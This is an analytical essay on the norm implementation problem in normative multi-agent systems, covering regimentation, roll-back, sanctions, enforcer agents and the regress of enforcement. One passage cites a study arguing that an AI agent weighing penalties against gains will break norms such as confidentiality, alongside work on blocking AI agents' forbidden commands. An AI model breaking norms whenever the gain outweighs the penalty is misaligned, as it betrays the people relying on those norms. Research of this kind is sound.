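# The Norm Implementation Problem: Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre on Making Agents Comply with Norms

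## The problem and the game model used to state it

The norm implementation problem is how to make the agents in a system comply with norms that someone has already chosen for them. An agent is anything that picks its own actions, such as a person, a program or a robot, and a norm is a standard of behaviour set for agents. Suppose, for example, that a library's borrowers ought to return books within three weeks. To get them to do so, the library might fine late borrowers, refuse to lend them anything more, or reward people who return their books on time. Each of these measures is an attempt to implement the three-week rule without changing it.

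In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre ask, "How to make agents comply with a set of norms in a system?" They divide the creation of a norm into design and implementation. Norm design settles what agents ought to do, such as by fixing the limit at three weeks in the library example. Norm implementation gets agents to do it, for example by setting the fine. They also distinguish implementation from checking compliance, which means deciding whether an existing organisation meets the rules that apply to it, such as whether a hospital follows medical regulations. A typical implementation question is how to design an auction so that the bidders cannot collude.

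Davide Grossi was then at the University of Amsterdam, Dov Gabbay at King's College London and the University of Luxembourg, and Leendert van der Torre also at Luxembourg. Their earliest version, *Ruling the Blocks World* (2009), is a draft dated 30 June. By November they had retitled and lengthened it, added a survey of how computer scientists use norms, and reworked several formal definitions. They filed both versions under one report number in the preprint series of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. The final text, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2010), is a thirty-page chapter in Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer's *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems* (2010), a Springer collection on formal methods for checking that agent programs behave as specified. The formulas below follow the November preprint.

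The chapter belongs to research on normative multi-agent systems, in which norms organise the interaction of several autonomous agents. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) required that agents in such a system be able to decide whether to follow the norms. They treated norms as soft constraints, which agents can break, leaving the system to deal with the breach. They quoted the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who had complained in 1993 that people specifying computer systems often just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so had no way to state what should happen when it occurred anyway. To address this complaint, a designer needs a model in which violations can happen and still count as violations.

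### States, moves and labels

The model starts from a set of states, W, each a snapshot of the system. For every action a there is a set of arrows, Rₐ, and an arrow from state w to state w′ means that doing a in w leads to w′. The arrows form a finite tree, with a single starting state and exactly one path from it to any other state. States that no arrow leaves are end states. An interpretation function, I, then attaches labels to states, and three kinds of label carry the game and the norms:

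- turn(i) marks a state in which agent i moves next.
- payoff(i, x) marks a state that is worth x to agent i, where x is an integer.
- viol(i) marks a violation state, one in which agent i has broken a norm.

Game theorists call a tree with turns and payoffs an extensive game. Most of the related work on norms used the strategic form instead, which is a table with each player's complete plans along the sides and the payoffs in the cells. Grossi and colleagues preferred trees because the table doesn't show the order of moves, and some ways of implementing a norm depend on that order. An official who fines late borrowers has to act after the borrower does, and nobody can undo a move because of its result until that result is known. They also preferred trees for a technical reason. An extensive game is already a labelled transition system, the structure in which logicians interpret statements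 about actions, so one formal language can describe both the game and the norms.

That language is a simple modal logic with two operators for each action. The box, [a]φ, is true in a state when every a-move from that state ends in a state where φ holds. The diamond, ⟨a⟩φ, is true when at least one a-move from that state ends in a state where φ holds. Since actions in the model are deterministic, an action has at most one result from any given state, and the two operators differ only where a is unavailable. There, ⟨a⟩φ is false for every φ, while [a]φ is true by default because there are no a-moves to check. So ⟨a⟩⊤ means that a is possible and [a]⊥ means that a is impossible, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true and ⊥ is one that is always false.

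A norm has the form

pre → [a]viol

The formula means that whenever the conditions pre hold, doing a leads to a violation state. The library's rule might be written as "if a borrower has had the book for three weeks, keeping it another day leads to viol(borrower)". Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre took this way of writing prohibitions from older work in logic, including a 1958 paper in which Alan Ross Anderson reduced the logic of obligation to the logic of necessity.

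The formula only constrains where the violation labels go. It does not prevent anyone from doing a or penalize them for it. Many trees satisfy it, including every tree in which a is unavailable whenever pre holds, since [a]viol is then vacuously true. Implementing the norm means choosing a tree that satisfies the formula and in which agents either cannot reach the violation state or have no reason to go there.

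### The robot arm's game

Grossi and colleagues use one toy example throughout, the blocks world, a standard exercise in AI planning in which a robot arm stacks blocks. At the start, block b sits on block a, block a sits on the floor (written d in the formulas), and block c stands beside them with nothing on it. In the textbook version, the arm can move a block only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it, so the arm can put b on c but cannot move a.

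The authors drop that restriction. Their arm can pick up a with b still on it and set the pair down on c. They suppose that the designer dislikes this, perhaps without being able to prevent it, and so a law of the toy world turns into a norm. The arm becomes an autonomous agent and the designer a legislator. The norm reads:

pre → [move(a,d,c)(i)] viol(i)

Here move(a,d,c)(i) is the arm's move of block a from the floor to c, and pre stands for four conditions: a is on the floor, c is clear, a is not clear, and it is the arm's turn. Whenever all four hold, making the move is a violation. The paper's full formula also includes the physical result, that a ends up on c with something still on top of it. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre write "−" for the forbidden move and "+" for the permitted move of putting b on c. These two moves give a tree with three states.

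| State | How the arm gets there | Payoff to the arm | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | starting state; the arm's turn | none yet | no |
| w2 | + (moves b onto c) | 0 | no |
| w3 | − (moves a, with b on it, onto c) | 1 | yes, viol(i) |

Left alone, the arm violates the norm, because it gets 1 for doing so and 0 for complying. It responds only to payoffs, so the label viol(i) does not affect its choice. The implementation problem is to find which transformations of this tree guarantee that the arm complies. Grossi and colleagues treat each way of implementing a norm as a game update, a procedure that turns one game into another, whether by removing a move, changing a payoff or adding a player who punishes. A full account of a method therefore needs the game without the norm, the game with it, the procedure that turns the first into the second, and a criterion for compliance.

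The tree doesn't determine which norm the designer had in mind. It could have been an obligation to do +, a prohibition on −, an obligation to reach w2 or a prohibition on reaching w3. All four put the violation label on the same state, and implementation uses only this label. In a bigger tree the four norms could label different states, but that difference would also belong to norm design.

### Equilibrium, mechanism design and the assumptions

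Predicting behaviour is trivial when one player makes one move, but with a second player it takes an equilibrium concept. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose a borrower can return a book or keep it, and a librarian can then fine a borrower who keeps it or let the matter drop. Returning the book is worth 1 to the borrower and 2 to the librarian. Keeping it is worth 2 to the borrower if the librarian lets the matter drop and 0 if the librarian imposes a fine. Because the librarian hates paperwork, letting the matter drop is worth 1 to the librarian and fining is worth 0. "Return the book" and "fine anyone who keeps one" then form a Nash equilibrium. The borrower would lose by keeping the book, and the librarian would gain nothing by withdrawing the threat, since the borrower returns the book and no fine is ever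 imposed.

But the threat is empty, because a librarian who actually faced a missing book would let the matter drop. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point of the tree. In a finite game with perfect information, it can be found by backward induction, which starts with the best choice at the last move, then finds the best choice at the move before it given what will follow, and so on back to the start. In the example, the librarian lets the matter drop, so the borrower keeps the book.

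Grossi and colleagues mention the centipede game as a case where economic incentives alone may not produce the desired behaviour, and where other writers have turned to norms and trust. Two players take turns removing either one or two pennies from a pile of a thousand, and the game ends as soon as someone takes two. Backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first, leads the first player to take two pennies immediately, leaving 998 on the table.

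Mechanism design is the branch of economics that sets the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre take the word "implementation" from this field and the closely related implementation theory, and they warn readers that it does not mean writing code. They borrow the field's outlook more than its results, leaving aside the details of equilibrium concepts and describing their trees as basically a kind of process model.

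Several assumptions keep the model simple. Players move in turn and have perfect information, so each knows every move made so far. Everyone knows a norm as soon as it exists and accepts that it exists, even while breaking it. The authors set aside how norms spread through a population and why agents come to accept them. The agents have no modelled beliefs or intentions and no sense of duty. They are "game-theoretic agents" who choose the highest payoff, a simplification the authors call necessary at such an early stage of the theory.

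These assumptions remove much of what makes rules hard to enforce in practice. Nobody has to detect a violation, because the label viol(i) is correct by definition and anyone who moves later knows what happened. The designer knows what each outcome is worth to the arm, because the tree lists the payoffs. Librarians, by contrast, can only guess how large a fine would get a borrower to return a late book, even though they know it is late.

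### Separating implementation from norm design

Grossi and colleagues assume that one can study implementation separately from the choice of norms, which they say goes against common opinion. On the opposing view, a designer choosing between norms has to ask how each could be put into effect. If no available method can secure the chosen norm, agents will ignore it, and people who see one rule flouted may lose faith in the whole system of rules. Grossi and colleagues think this danger is especially real for legal systems. On the opposing view, an unenforceable norm is a bad choice, and a theory that takes the norms as given leaves out the difficult part of the problem.

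Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre reply briefly that a choice among norms has to take the available implementations into account, but that this doesn't count against studying implementation separately. The reply is sound as far as it goes. A designer who wants to know whether a norm is enforceable needs some account of the methods of enforcement and what each can achieve, and someone has to work out that account for norms in general before anyone can apply it to a particular norm. The objection shows that designers need to know about both norms and implementation when they decide, but not that researchers must study both at once.

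The authors also draw on ordinary engineering practice to argue for separating norms from their implementation. They would specify the agents, then the norms, and then how the two fit together, just as an organisation can define its posts before it knows who will fill them. They argue that it makes sense to specify which states the system should avoid before specifying how to avoid them. If one method of implementation fails, the designer can replace it without changing the norms. For example, a library whose fines do not work can try suspending borrowers while keeping its three-week loan limit.

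The separation is less clean than this suggests. One of the methods Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre later describe changes the norms themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a problem that takes the norms as given. They also concede in their conclusion that implementing a new norm may disrupt the implementation of others. A designer with many norms may then have to check the others before changing how one is implemented, and may find that two norms, each enforceable alone, cannot be enforced together.

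## Removing moves, undoing outcomes and changing payoffs

The simplest way to make the robot arm comply is to take away its forbidden move. A designer can also undo a bad result after the arm moves, or change what each result is worth to the arm. None of these methods needs another agent to police the arm.

### Regimentation

Regimentation makes a violation impossible by removing the moves that lead to it. Grossi and colleagues define it as an update that replaces Rₐ, the set of arrows for action a, with a smaller set R′ₐ:

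R′ₐ = Rₐ − {(w, w′) | preₐ holds in w and viol(i) holds in w′}

Here preₐ stands for the conditions under which the norm forbids a. The update deletes an a-arrow only if the arrow starts in a state where preₐ holds and ends in a violation state. In the arm's game, the only such arrow is the "−" move from w1 to w3. Without it, the arm can only play "+", reach w2 and get a payoff of 0. The update leaves w3 in the set of states with no path leading to it, so the designer must also delete w3 to keep the model a tree.

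After the update, this formula holds throughout the game:

(on(a,d) ∧ clear(c) ∧ ¬clear(a) ∧ turn(i)) → [move(a,d,c)(i)]⊥

It means that the arm cannot move a from the floor to c while something is on top of a. Before the update, the arm could make the move whenever a was on the floor, c was clear and it was the arm's turn. Now a must be clear as well:

(on(a,d) ∧ clear(c) ∧ clear(a) ∧ turn(i)) ↔ ⟨move(a,d,c)(i)⟩⊤

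The November preprint has ¬clear(a) in this second formula, which must be a slip, since it would let the arm move a only when a is covered. The corrected formula is the ordinary textbook rule for moving a block, which a planner might take as a law of nature. The textbook blocks world is therefore the regimented version of the paper's own, the world a legislator would get by making the norm unbreakable.

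Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre's example from practice is AMELI, a software platform for running markets and similar institutions among agents written by different people. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) explain in *AMELI* that each agent can communicate only with a program called its governor. When an agent submits a bid, the governor forwards it to another program, which checks it against the rules of the market and the state of trading so far. A valid bid goes through to the other traders. If the bid is invalid, the governor sends the agent a message that its action has failed. In a sample run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros, and AMELI rejected the bid.

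This works because every message has to pass through AMELI. A filter can stop an agent from sending a forbidden message, but it cannot by itself make the agent send a required one. AMELI's governors therefore keep a list of each agent's outstanding obligations, such as paying for goods after an accepted offer, and cross them off as the agent meets them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the return of library books as an example of a norm that nobody can regiment. A designer could delete the arrow for keeping a book another day from the model, but no library can stop a borrower from keeping the book. The update describes what regimentation would achieve, but not whether the designer can carry it out.

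Regimentation can also leave an agent with no moves. If every move open to the arm in some state breaks a norm, regimentation removes them all, and the game stops at a state with no payoff. To prevent this, the designer would also have to remove the earlier moves that lead to that state, which the update does not do.

### Retarded preconditions

An ordinary precondition must hold before an agent can act, while a retarded, or delayed, precondition is checked on the result of the action. Suppose a norm forbids throwing a 6 with a die. With an ordinary precondition, the only way to regiment the norm is to ban throwing altogether, since nobody can tell beforehand how the die will land. With a retarded precondition, the player may throw, but a 6 leads to a roll-back to the state of the game before the throw. Grossi and colleagues compare this to a database that accepts an update unless another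 update has interfered with it, in which case it restores the earlier data.

To express this idea, they add two operators to their logic. The formula [φ | a]ψ is true in a state when every a-move from it that ends in a φ-state also ends in a ψ-state. The formula ⟨φ | a⟩ψ is true when at least one a-move ends in a state where both φ and ψ hold. In a footnote they point out that dynamic logic, a standard logic of programs, can already express the first operator as [a; ?φ]ψ, meaning "do a, then test whether φ holds; if it does, ψ holds too". Their own basic language can also express both operators, because [φ | a]ψ is equivalent to [a](φ → ψ), and ⟨φ | a⟩ψ to ⟨a⟩(φ ∧ ψ).

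Their worked example is a taller tower. Block a sits on the floor with b on top of it and e on top of b, and c stands clear beside them. The arm moves a onto c, and there are three possible results. The designer tolerates only the one in which the arm slides a out so carefully that e is still on b afterwards. Three formulas, which apply whenever the blocks are in the starting position, express this:

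- ⟨on(e,b) | move(a,d,c)⟩⊤ means that the arm can make the move and leave e on b.
- [¬on(e,b) | move(a,d,c)]⊥ means that the move never ends with e off b.
- [on(e,b) | move(a,d,c)]on(a,c) means that if the move leaves e on b, then a ends up on c.

This example conflicts with the basic model, in which actions are deterministic, because its move has three possible results. Grossi and colleagues mention here that they are assuming indeterminacy, but they do not withdraw the earlier condition. If they kept it, retarded preconditions would add nothing. An action whose only result is acceptable needs no checking. If the only result is a violation, the designer might as well regiment the action, since no acceptable result could pass the check.

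The other problem is that the formulas don't describe undoing anything. By the equivalence above, the second formula means that e is on b after every possible move, which contradicts the story, where the tower may well topple. The formula becomes true if the designer deletes the arrows to the two bad results, but this is regimentation again, and it would require control over how the blocks fall. A roll-back would instead keep those arrows and add a move from each bad result back to the start.

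Game theorists usually model a die by adding a player called nature, who moves at random. This would remove the conflict with determinism, since throwing the die would lead to a single state in which nature picks one of six faces. It would also make the difference from regimentation clear, because the arrow to the 6 would belong to nature, and the designer could only decide what happens after it, not delete it. But a finite tree has no loops, so each roll-back would need a new copy of the starting state, and no fixed number of copies could rule out another 6. In their conclusion, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre suggest reactive Kripke models, in which following one arrow can change which other arrows are available, and leave the details to further research.

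Some of their informal examples do not involve undoing the action either. They cite Admiral Nelson, who defied orders and became a hero because he defeated the Spanish fleet, but would have faced a court martial if he had lost. The court martial would have punished his disobedience without undoing the defeat.

### Blocking moves while the system runs

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre also compare roll-back with regimentation using the rule that nobody should take the same action three times in a row. Roll-back lets the system wait for the third action and undo it, whereas regimentation, they argue, requires the system to predict whether the agent will act three times rather than two or four. That claim is too strong. Each state in a tree has only one path leading to it, so a system that remembers the path can let the agent act twice and then block the third attempt. Prediction becomes necessary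 when the third action is the only move left. Blocking it would leave the agent with no move, so the system should have steered the agent elsewhere one or two moves earlier.

*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) examines how far ahead such a system has to look. It represents the blocking by a guard, a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the states the system may enter next. Ideally, a guard prevents every violation, allows all compliant behaviour and never halts the system.

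In one of their examples, the system starts in s0 and can go to s1 or s4. From s1 it can only go to s2 and then to s3, which violates the norm. From s4 it goes to s5, where it can stay forever without a violation. A guard with a lookahead of two steps detects no violation in s1 or s2, so it lets the system enter s1. From there s3 is within range, so the guard blocks the only way forward and the system is stuck. A guard with a lookahead of three steps detects s3 from s0 and leaves only the path through s4 open.

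Alechina and colleagues proved that for safety norms, which require that something bad never happens, a long enough lookahead lets a guard block every violation and nothing else, provided that compliance is possible. If the norm is that some condition must hold in every state, the lookahead never has to exceed the number of states. A single step is enough if the designer lists the bad states once, before the system starts, including all those from which a violation has become unavoidable.

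Norms that require something to happen eventually, with no deadline, are harder. Guards can enforce them, but in general only by blocking some compliant behaviour. If a guard forces agents to act at some point, it also rules out those who would have complied a little later. If it never forces them, they can put the action off forever. A rule that borrowers must return their books some day would be a norm of this kind. The three-week rule is different because a late borrower breaks it at a definite moment.

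With roll-back, a system needs less of this foresight but must be able to undo moves, and undoing only the last one may not be enough. In the example with s1 and s4, a system that steps back from s3 to s2 can only go to s3 again. It has to return to s0, so it must be able to undo three steps instead of predicting them.

### Perfect enforcement

Perfect enforcement changes the payoffs but removes no moves. In the arm's game, the update makes complying worth 1 and violating worth 0, so [+]payoff(i,1) and [−]payoff(i,0) are both true in w1.

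The tree still has its three states and two arrows, and viol(i) still labels w3. The arm can violate the norm, but it would be worse off if it did. Grossi and colleagues include fines, side payments and combinations under this heading, as long as the change in payoffs is certain.

Their general condition in the November preprint uses Max(i), agent i's highest payoff at any end state with a violation. If the game has end states without a violation, at least one of them must give i a payoff higher than Max(i). The designer has to calculate Max(i) after changing the payoffs. Otherwise their own example would fail the condition, because complying now gives a payoff of 1, which is no more than violating gave before the change.

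The original payoffs are 0 for complying and 1 for violating, so a fine of 2 would satisfy the condition by reducing the payoff for violating to −1. A fine of 1 would not, because the arm would get 0 either way. The condition sets no upper limit on fines, although Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre mention the common view that very high penalties make a system less efficient by leaving agents with no incentive once they have broken a norm. For example, a library that charged the maximum fine on the first late day would give a late borrower no reason to return the book quickly.

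With a single player, the condition is enough to secure compliance, as long as the violation label carries over to the end of the game. The player can reach any end state and picks the one that pays most, which is then a compliant one. With two players it can fail, because the outcome that makes compliance attractive may depend on somebody else's choice. Suppose i can violate the norm, which ends the game, or comply, which hands the move to j:

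| i's choice | j's choice | Payoff to i | Payoff to j | Violation by i? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violate | none | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Comply | left | 2 | 0 | no |
| Comply | right | 0 | 1 | no |

Max(i) is 1, and a compliant end state gives i 2, so the game meets the November condition. But j prefers right, which gives j 1, to left, which gives j 0. Since i can work this out, i expects 0 from complying and 1 from violating, and violates the norm. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is also the only Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so choosing a less demanding equilibrium concept would not help.

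Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre write that adding more players would not be a problem, and that subgame-perfect equilibrium would then become relevant. The example shows that the condition itself would also have to change. Their June draft was closer in one respect, because it applied the condition at each choice. Wherever a violating move gives i a payoff, i must also have a compliant move, one step away, that gives a higher payoff. The game in the table correctly fails this test, because complying leads to j's turn and gives i no payoff yet. But the June condition only compares payoffs one step away, so it cannot handle games in which i has to wait for the reward.

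A general condition combining the two ideas would require that, whenever it is i's turn, some compliant move is worth more to i than every violating move, given how everyone will play from then on. In the table, complying is worth 0 to i because j will go right, so the designer needs to lower the value of violating below 0, which a fine of 2 would do.

### Blocking a violation or leaving it possible

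In the one-player game, regimentation and perfect enforcement both lead the arm to w2. The reasons for choosing one over the other must therefore come from outside the model, mainly from the mistakes that agents and designers make.

Regimentation makes a system more predictable, because agents cannot break the norm even by accident. According to Grossi and colleagues, policymakers often favour it for this reason. But policymakers make mistakes, and they cannot foresee every situation in which a norm will apply. If they leave violation possible, an agent in an unforeseen case can break the norm and accept the penalty. Grossi and colleagues think this is why most people prefer enforcement, at least where the legal system is reliable.

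This flexibility is a drawback when no gain should justify a violation. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that an AI agent that weighs the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain will break it whenever the gain is large enough. They therefore want designers, where they can, to remove the actions that would violate norms such as confidentiality. They accept that this won't work for norms that need case-by-case interpretation, such as those against misleading people, because nobody can list the forbidden actions in advance.

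Blocking also depends on how good the blocking mechanism is. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes checking the commands of AI agents that run buildings against a simulation of the building, so that forbidden commands never reach the equipment. If the simulation is wrong, it may block a harmless command or let a harmful one through. Ghoroghi leaves the choice between blocking violations of a norm and auditing them afterwards as an open research question.

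Even when blocking is reliable, its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, imagine a postal service whose couriers must wait while recipients open their parcels and confirm that the contents are intact. Nobody would end up with a damaged parcel, but deliveries would be slow and somebody would always have to be at home. For most parcels, dealing with complaints afterwards would be easier. They also point out that if agents can break the rules, their record of compliance can serve as a measure of reputation.

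Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre expect most institutions to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the rest. A sample program in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, does this for a simulated train station. The program automatically fines passengers 10 euros for entering the platform without a ticket, and blocks them if they then try to board a train.

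## Agents who punish and reward, and who controls them

Perfect enforcement assumes that a change in payoffs always reaches the agent. Grossi and colleagues admit that this is hard to arrange, because somebody usually has to impose the sanction. A late borrower pays a fine because a librarian charges it, and the librarian might forget, take pity or take a bribe. The paper's next update therefore adds the enforcer to the game as a second player, j, who moves after agent i and decides whether to punish or reward it.

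### Adding an enforcer

The update extends the tree at its ends. Every end state w of the old game gets two copies, (w,1) and (w,2). The action reward(i) leads from w to (w,1), and punish(i) leads from w to (w,2). The old end states thus become states in which j chooses, and the copies become the new end states. If i's payoff at w was x, the new payoffs must satisfy two conditions:

- reward(i) leaves i with at least x.
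- punish(i) leaves i with less than x.

The November preprint keeps all the labels on the old states unchanged, but the old end states also need the label turn(j), since otherwise it would never be j's turn.

Two enforcement norms then set out j's role:

(turn(j) ∧ viol(i)) → [reward(i)]viol(j)

(turn(j) ∧ ¬viol(i)) → [punish(i)]viol(j)

On j's turn, rewarding an agent that has broken its norm is a violation by j, and so is punishing an agent that has complied. In the robot arm's game, this gives four possible endings:

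| The arm's move | j's move | Payoff to the arm | Violation by j? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + (complies) | reward | 1 | no |
| + (complies) | punish | 0 | yes |
| − (violates) | reward | 1 | yes |
| − (violates) | punish | 0 | no |

Neither norm requires j to look for violations, which real enforcers must do. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum therefore divided enforcement norms into check norms and reaction norms, and both of j's norms are of the second type. In their example, based on organ allocation in Spain, the underlying norm forbids the national transplant organisation to use racial data when it allocates organs. A check norm requires an inspecting authority to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires it to fine a hospital where racial data influenced the allocation.

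### How severe the punishment must be

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre explain in prose that punishment leaves i with less than it would have got by avoiding the violation, but their formula requires only that punishment leave i with less than it had just before j moved. The difference matters when a violation is very profitable. Suppose complying is worth 0 to i, violating is worth 10, and j's punishment takes away 1. A punished violator ends up with 9, which satisfies the formula because it is less than 10. If j's reward for complying leaves i at 0, as the update allows, i will violate the norm even though j always punishes and rewards as required.

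The definition should also require that i get less from a punished violation than from rewarded compliance. In the example, j could meet this condition by taking away 11 instead of 1, or by raising the payoff for complying to 10. The arm's game already meets it, because the payoff is 0 for a punished violation and 1 for rewarded compliance. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre may have had such a condition in mind in their June draft, which compared the punished payoff with a separate payoff, z. But z does not appear in the line that should define it, which refers instead to the payoff at a violation state. They dropped the comparison in November.

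To apply the condition, a designer has to know how much a punishment matters to the agent. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum doubted that designers of open systems could know this, because different developers write the agents. Imprisoning a program serves no purpose, and most programs would not treat probation as a warning, as people usually do. The three researchers thought two kinds of sanction made sense for software. The institution can restrict what the agent does next, for example by banning it from an auction, or it can act on the agent's behalf, for example by taking a fine out of a deposit the agent paid on entering. Even so, a ban only deters an agent that needs to come back.

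### Keeping the enforcer loyal

The enforcer is also an agent, and will follow the enforcement norms only if it has no better option. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre consider two remedies, both of which they have already used on the arm.

One option is to regiment the enforcement norms by removing j's disloyal moves, so that j can only reward compliance and only punish violations. The formula in the November preprint fails because it swaps the two cases. It deletes punishments of a violator and rewards of a complier that count as violations by j, but no such moves exist, so it deletes nothing. The corrected update leaves j with a single move in each state, and the arm gets 1 for complying and 0 for violating. The authors point out that this is equivalent to perfect enforcement. An enforcer without choices is just a device for changing payoffs, like the train station program that fines passengers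 automatically.

The other remedy is to reward j for following the enforcement norms. The update gives j a payoff of 0 wherever j has broken an enforcement norm and 1 everywhere else. Grossi and colleagues summarise the resulting game in a table, with i's payoff first in each pair. For j, "+" means following the enforcement norms and "−" means breaking them.

| | j plays − | j plays + |
|---|---|---|
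| **i plays −** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **i plays +** | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

They correctly claim that the bottom right cell, where both comply, is the only Nash equilibrium in this table. Whatever i does, j gets 1 from "+" and 0 from "−", so j plays "+". Then i gets 1 for complying and 0 for violating, so i complies.

The tree gives a different answer. Since j moves after seeing what i has done, j's strategy has to specify a response to each of i's moves, and with two possible responses to each move there are four strategies. The table leaves out two of them, always rewarding and always punishing. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre do not work through all four, but their payoffs are enough to do so:

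| j's strategy | Payoffs if i complies | Payoffs if i violates | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward compliance, punish violation | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | yes, with i complying |
| Always reward | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | yes, with i complying |
| Always punish | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | yes, with i violating |
| Punish compliance, reward violation | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | no |

The game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises, and i breaks the norm in one of them. In that equilibrium, j's strategy is to punish i whether or not i complies, so i would still get 0 if it complied. Player j would not gain by changing its strategy either, because punishing the violation already earns it the full payoff of 1.

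This equilibrium depends on j's threat to punish i even for complying. The threat is not credible, because if i did comply, j would get 1 for rewarding it and only 0 for punishing it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore excludes this case. It also excludes the equilibrium in which j always rewards, since j would do better to punish an actual violation. Only the outcome in which both comply, with j ready to punish a violation, is subgame-perfect. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre's conclusion still holds, but it needs a stronger equilibrium concept than the one they name. They missed the other equilibria because their table omits the order of moves, which was their reason for preferring trees.

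The bad equilibrium would be harder to dismiss if the example followed the paper's own definition, under which punishing an agent lowers its payoff. In the example, a compliant arm has 0 both before and after punishment. If punishment reduced this to −1, an arm that expected to be punished whatever it did would strictly prefer to violate the norm and get 0. A designer can remove this equilibrium by making the punishment for a violation worse than anything j can do to a compliant agent. An arm facing certain punishment would then comply, and j would gain by rewarding it.

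### The regress of enforcement

Paying j for loyalty raises the question of who makes the payment. The authors introduced enforcers because payoffs rarely change by themselves, yet j's payoffs now change without fail. If somebody has to check j's work and pay accordingly, that person needs norms as well, and may also break them. Grossi and colleagues call this the paradox behind norm implementation, that implementing norms is likely to require more norms. They express it in a formula:

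Implement(X) = Enforce(X \ Regiment(X))

Here X is a set of norms, and Regiment(X) contains the norms in X that the designer regiments or enforces automatically. The designer sets these aside, and Enforce adds to the remaining norms any new norms needed to enforce them. Suppose a library requires borrowers to return books within three weeks and forbids them to borrow more than ten at once. The lending software refuses an eleventh loan, so the designer sets aside the ten-book norm. The three-week norm remains, and new norms require librarians to fine late borrowers and forbid them to fine punctual ones. The designer then has to implement the librarians' norms, perhaps by adding norms for a head librarian. The process ends only at a level where every norm is regimented or automatically enforced, for example if the software imposes the fines.

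Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum had already published this formula, but their Regiment(X) included only regimented norms. Under their definition, the process would never end for the library. Borrowers could still return books late even if the software imposed every fine, so the three-week norm would stay in the set and need enforcing again. The later definition avoids this by also removing automatically enforced norms from the set.

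Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre used chess to show how the choice of levels affects a system. In an electronic chess program, players can only make legal moves, so no one can move a rook like a bishop. In a second version, players can make illegal moves, but a flawless referee detects and responds to all of them. A player might then make an illegal move on purpose, to distract an opponent or send a signal. The third version is a live contest, where the referee can make mistakes. The organisers may therefore have a committee that annuls games spoiled by the referee's errors, but the committee can fail too. Since players may get away with cheating, those who play fairly can earn their opponents' trust. The rules of chess are the same in all three versions, but the players' options and their reasons for using them differ.

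Human institutions usually end the regress by leaving some violations unpunished. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum's example is a supreme court, whose rulings are final even if they break a norm. Where the regress ends affects which norms people lower in the chain can break without punishment. If police officers were automatically punished for letting off speeding drivers they had caught, but not for failing to watch the road, drivers could speed unpunished wherever no officer was watching.

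Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre argued that electronic institutions need only one level of enforcement, because the designer writes the enforcers' programs and can expect them to act exactly as the institution requires. A fallible chess referee, for example, would be an unrealistic complication, since the designer could program a reliable one. Human institutions need more levels because their enforcers, such as police officers, are not programmed and have private goals and beliefs that the institution cannot inspect.

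This argument assumes that the designer has removed the enforcer's choice, which amounts to regimenting the enforcement norms, so it doesn't show that an enforcer with a choice needs no supervision. The designer also has to get the program right, since a referee with a bug may overlook illegal moves without any motive. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre acknowledged in a footnote that their assumption reflected the state of the art and could become obsolete. An electronic institution might one day hire outside agents as enforcers, and would then have the same problem as a human institution with its police.

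### Enforcers who control each other

Leendert van der Torre had worked on enforcement with the computer scientist Guido Boella. Their *Norm governed multiagent systems* (2003) models the normative system as several agents instead of a single authority. Their *Enforceable Social Laws* (2005) treats choosing a control system as separate from choosing the laws it enforces, and also considers monitoring when the system cannot observe everything. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre report Boella and van der Torre's argument that the regress can stop without a higher authority if enforcers control each other and do not cooperate.

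It is essential that the enforcers do not cooperate, but this may not be enough. Suppose two librarians are each supposed to fine late borrowers and report the other for failing to do so. Doing the job is worth 1 to a librarian. Shirking, which means neither fining nor reporting, is worth 2 if the other librarian doesn't report it and 0 if the other does. When both do their jobs, neither gains by shirking, so this is a Nash equilibrium and no head librarian is needed. But when both shirk, neither is reported, and a librarian who went back to work alone would drop from 2 to 1. This is also an equilibrium, and the librarians can end up in it without agreeing to shirk.

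The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a similar problem by simulation. In his norms game, agents can punish defectors at some loss to themselves. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, the result depended on the starting conditions and the history of the run, and either almost everyone defected or vengeful members kept order. Axelrod's metanorms game adds punishment for agents who fail to punish defectors. He made each of his 20 agents as ready to punish these agents as to punish defectors, with the same losses for punished and punisher in both cases. This made the society police itself, but it excluded agents who punish ordinary offenders while protecting their fellow enforcers.

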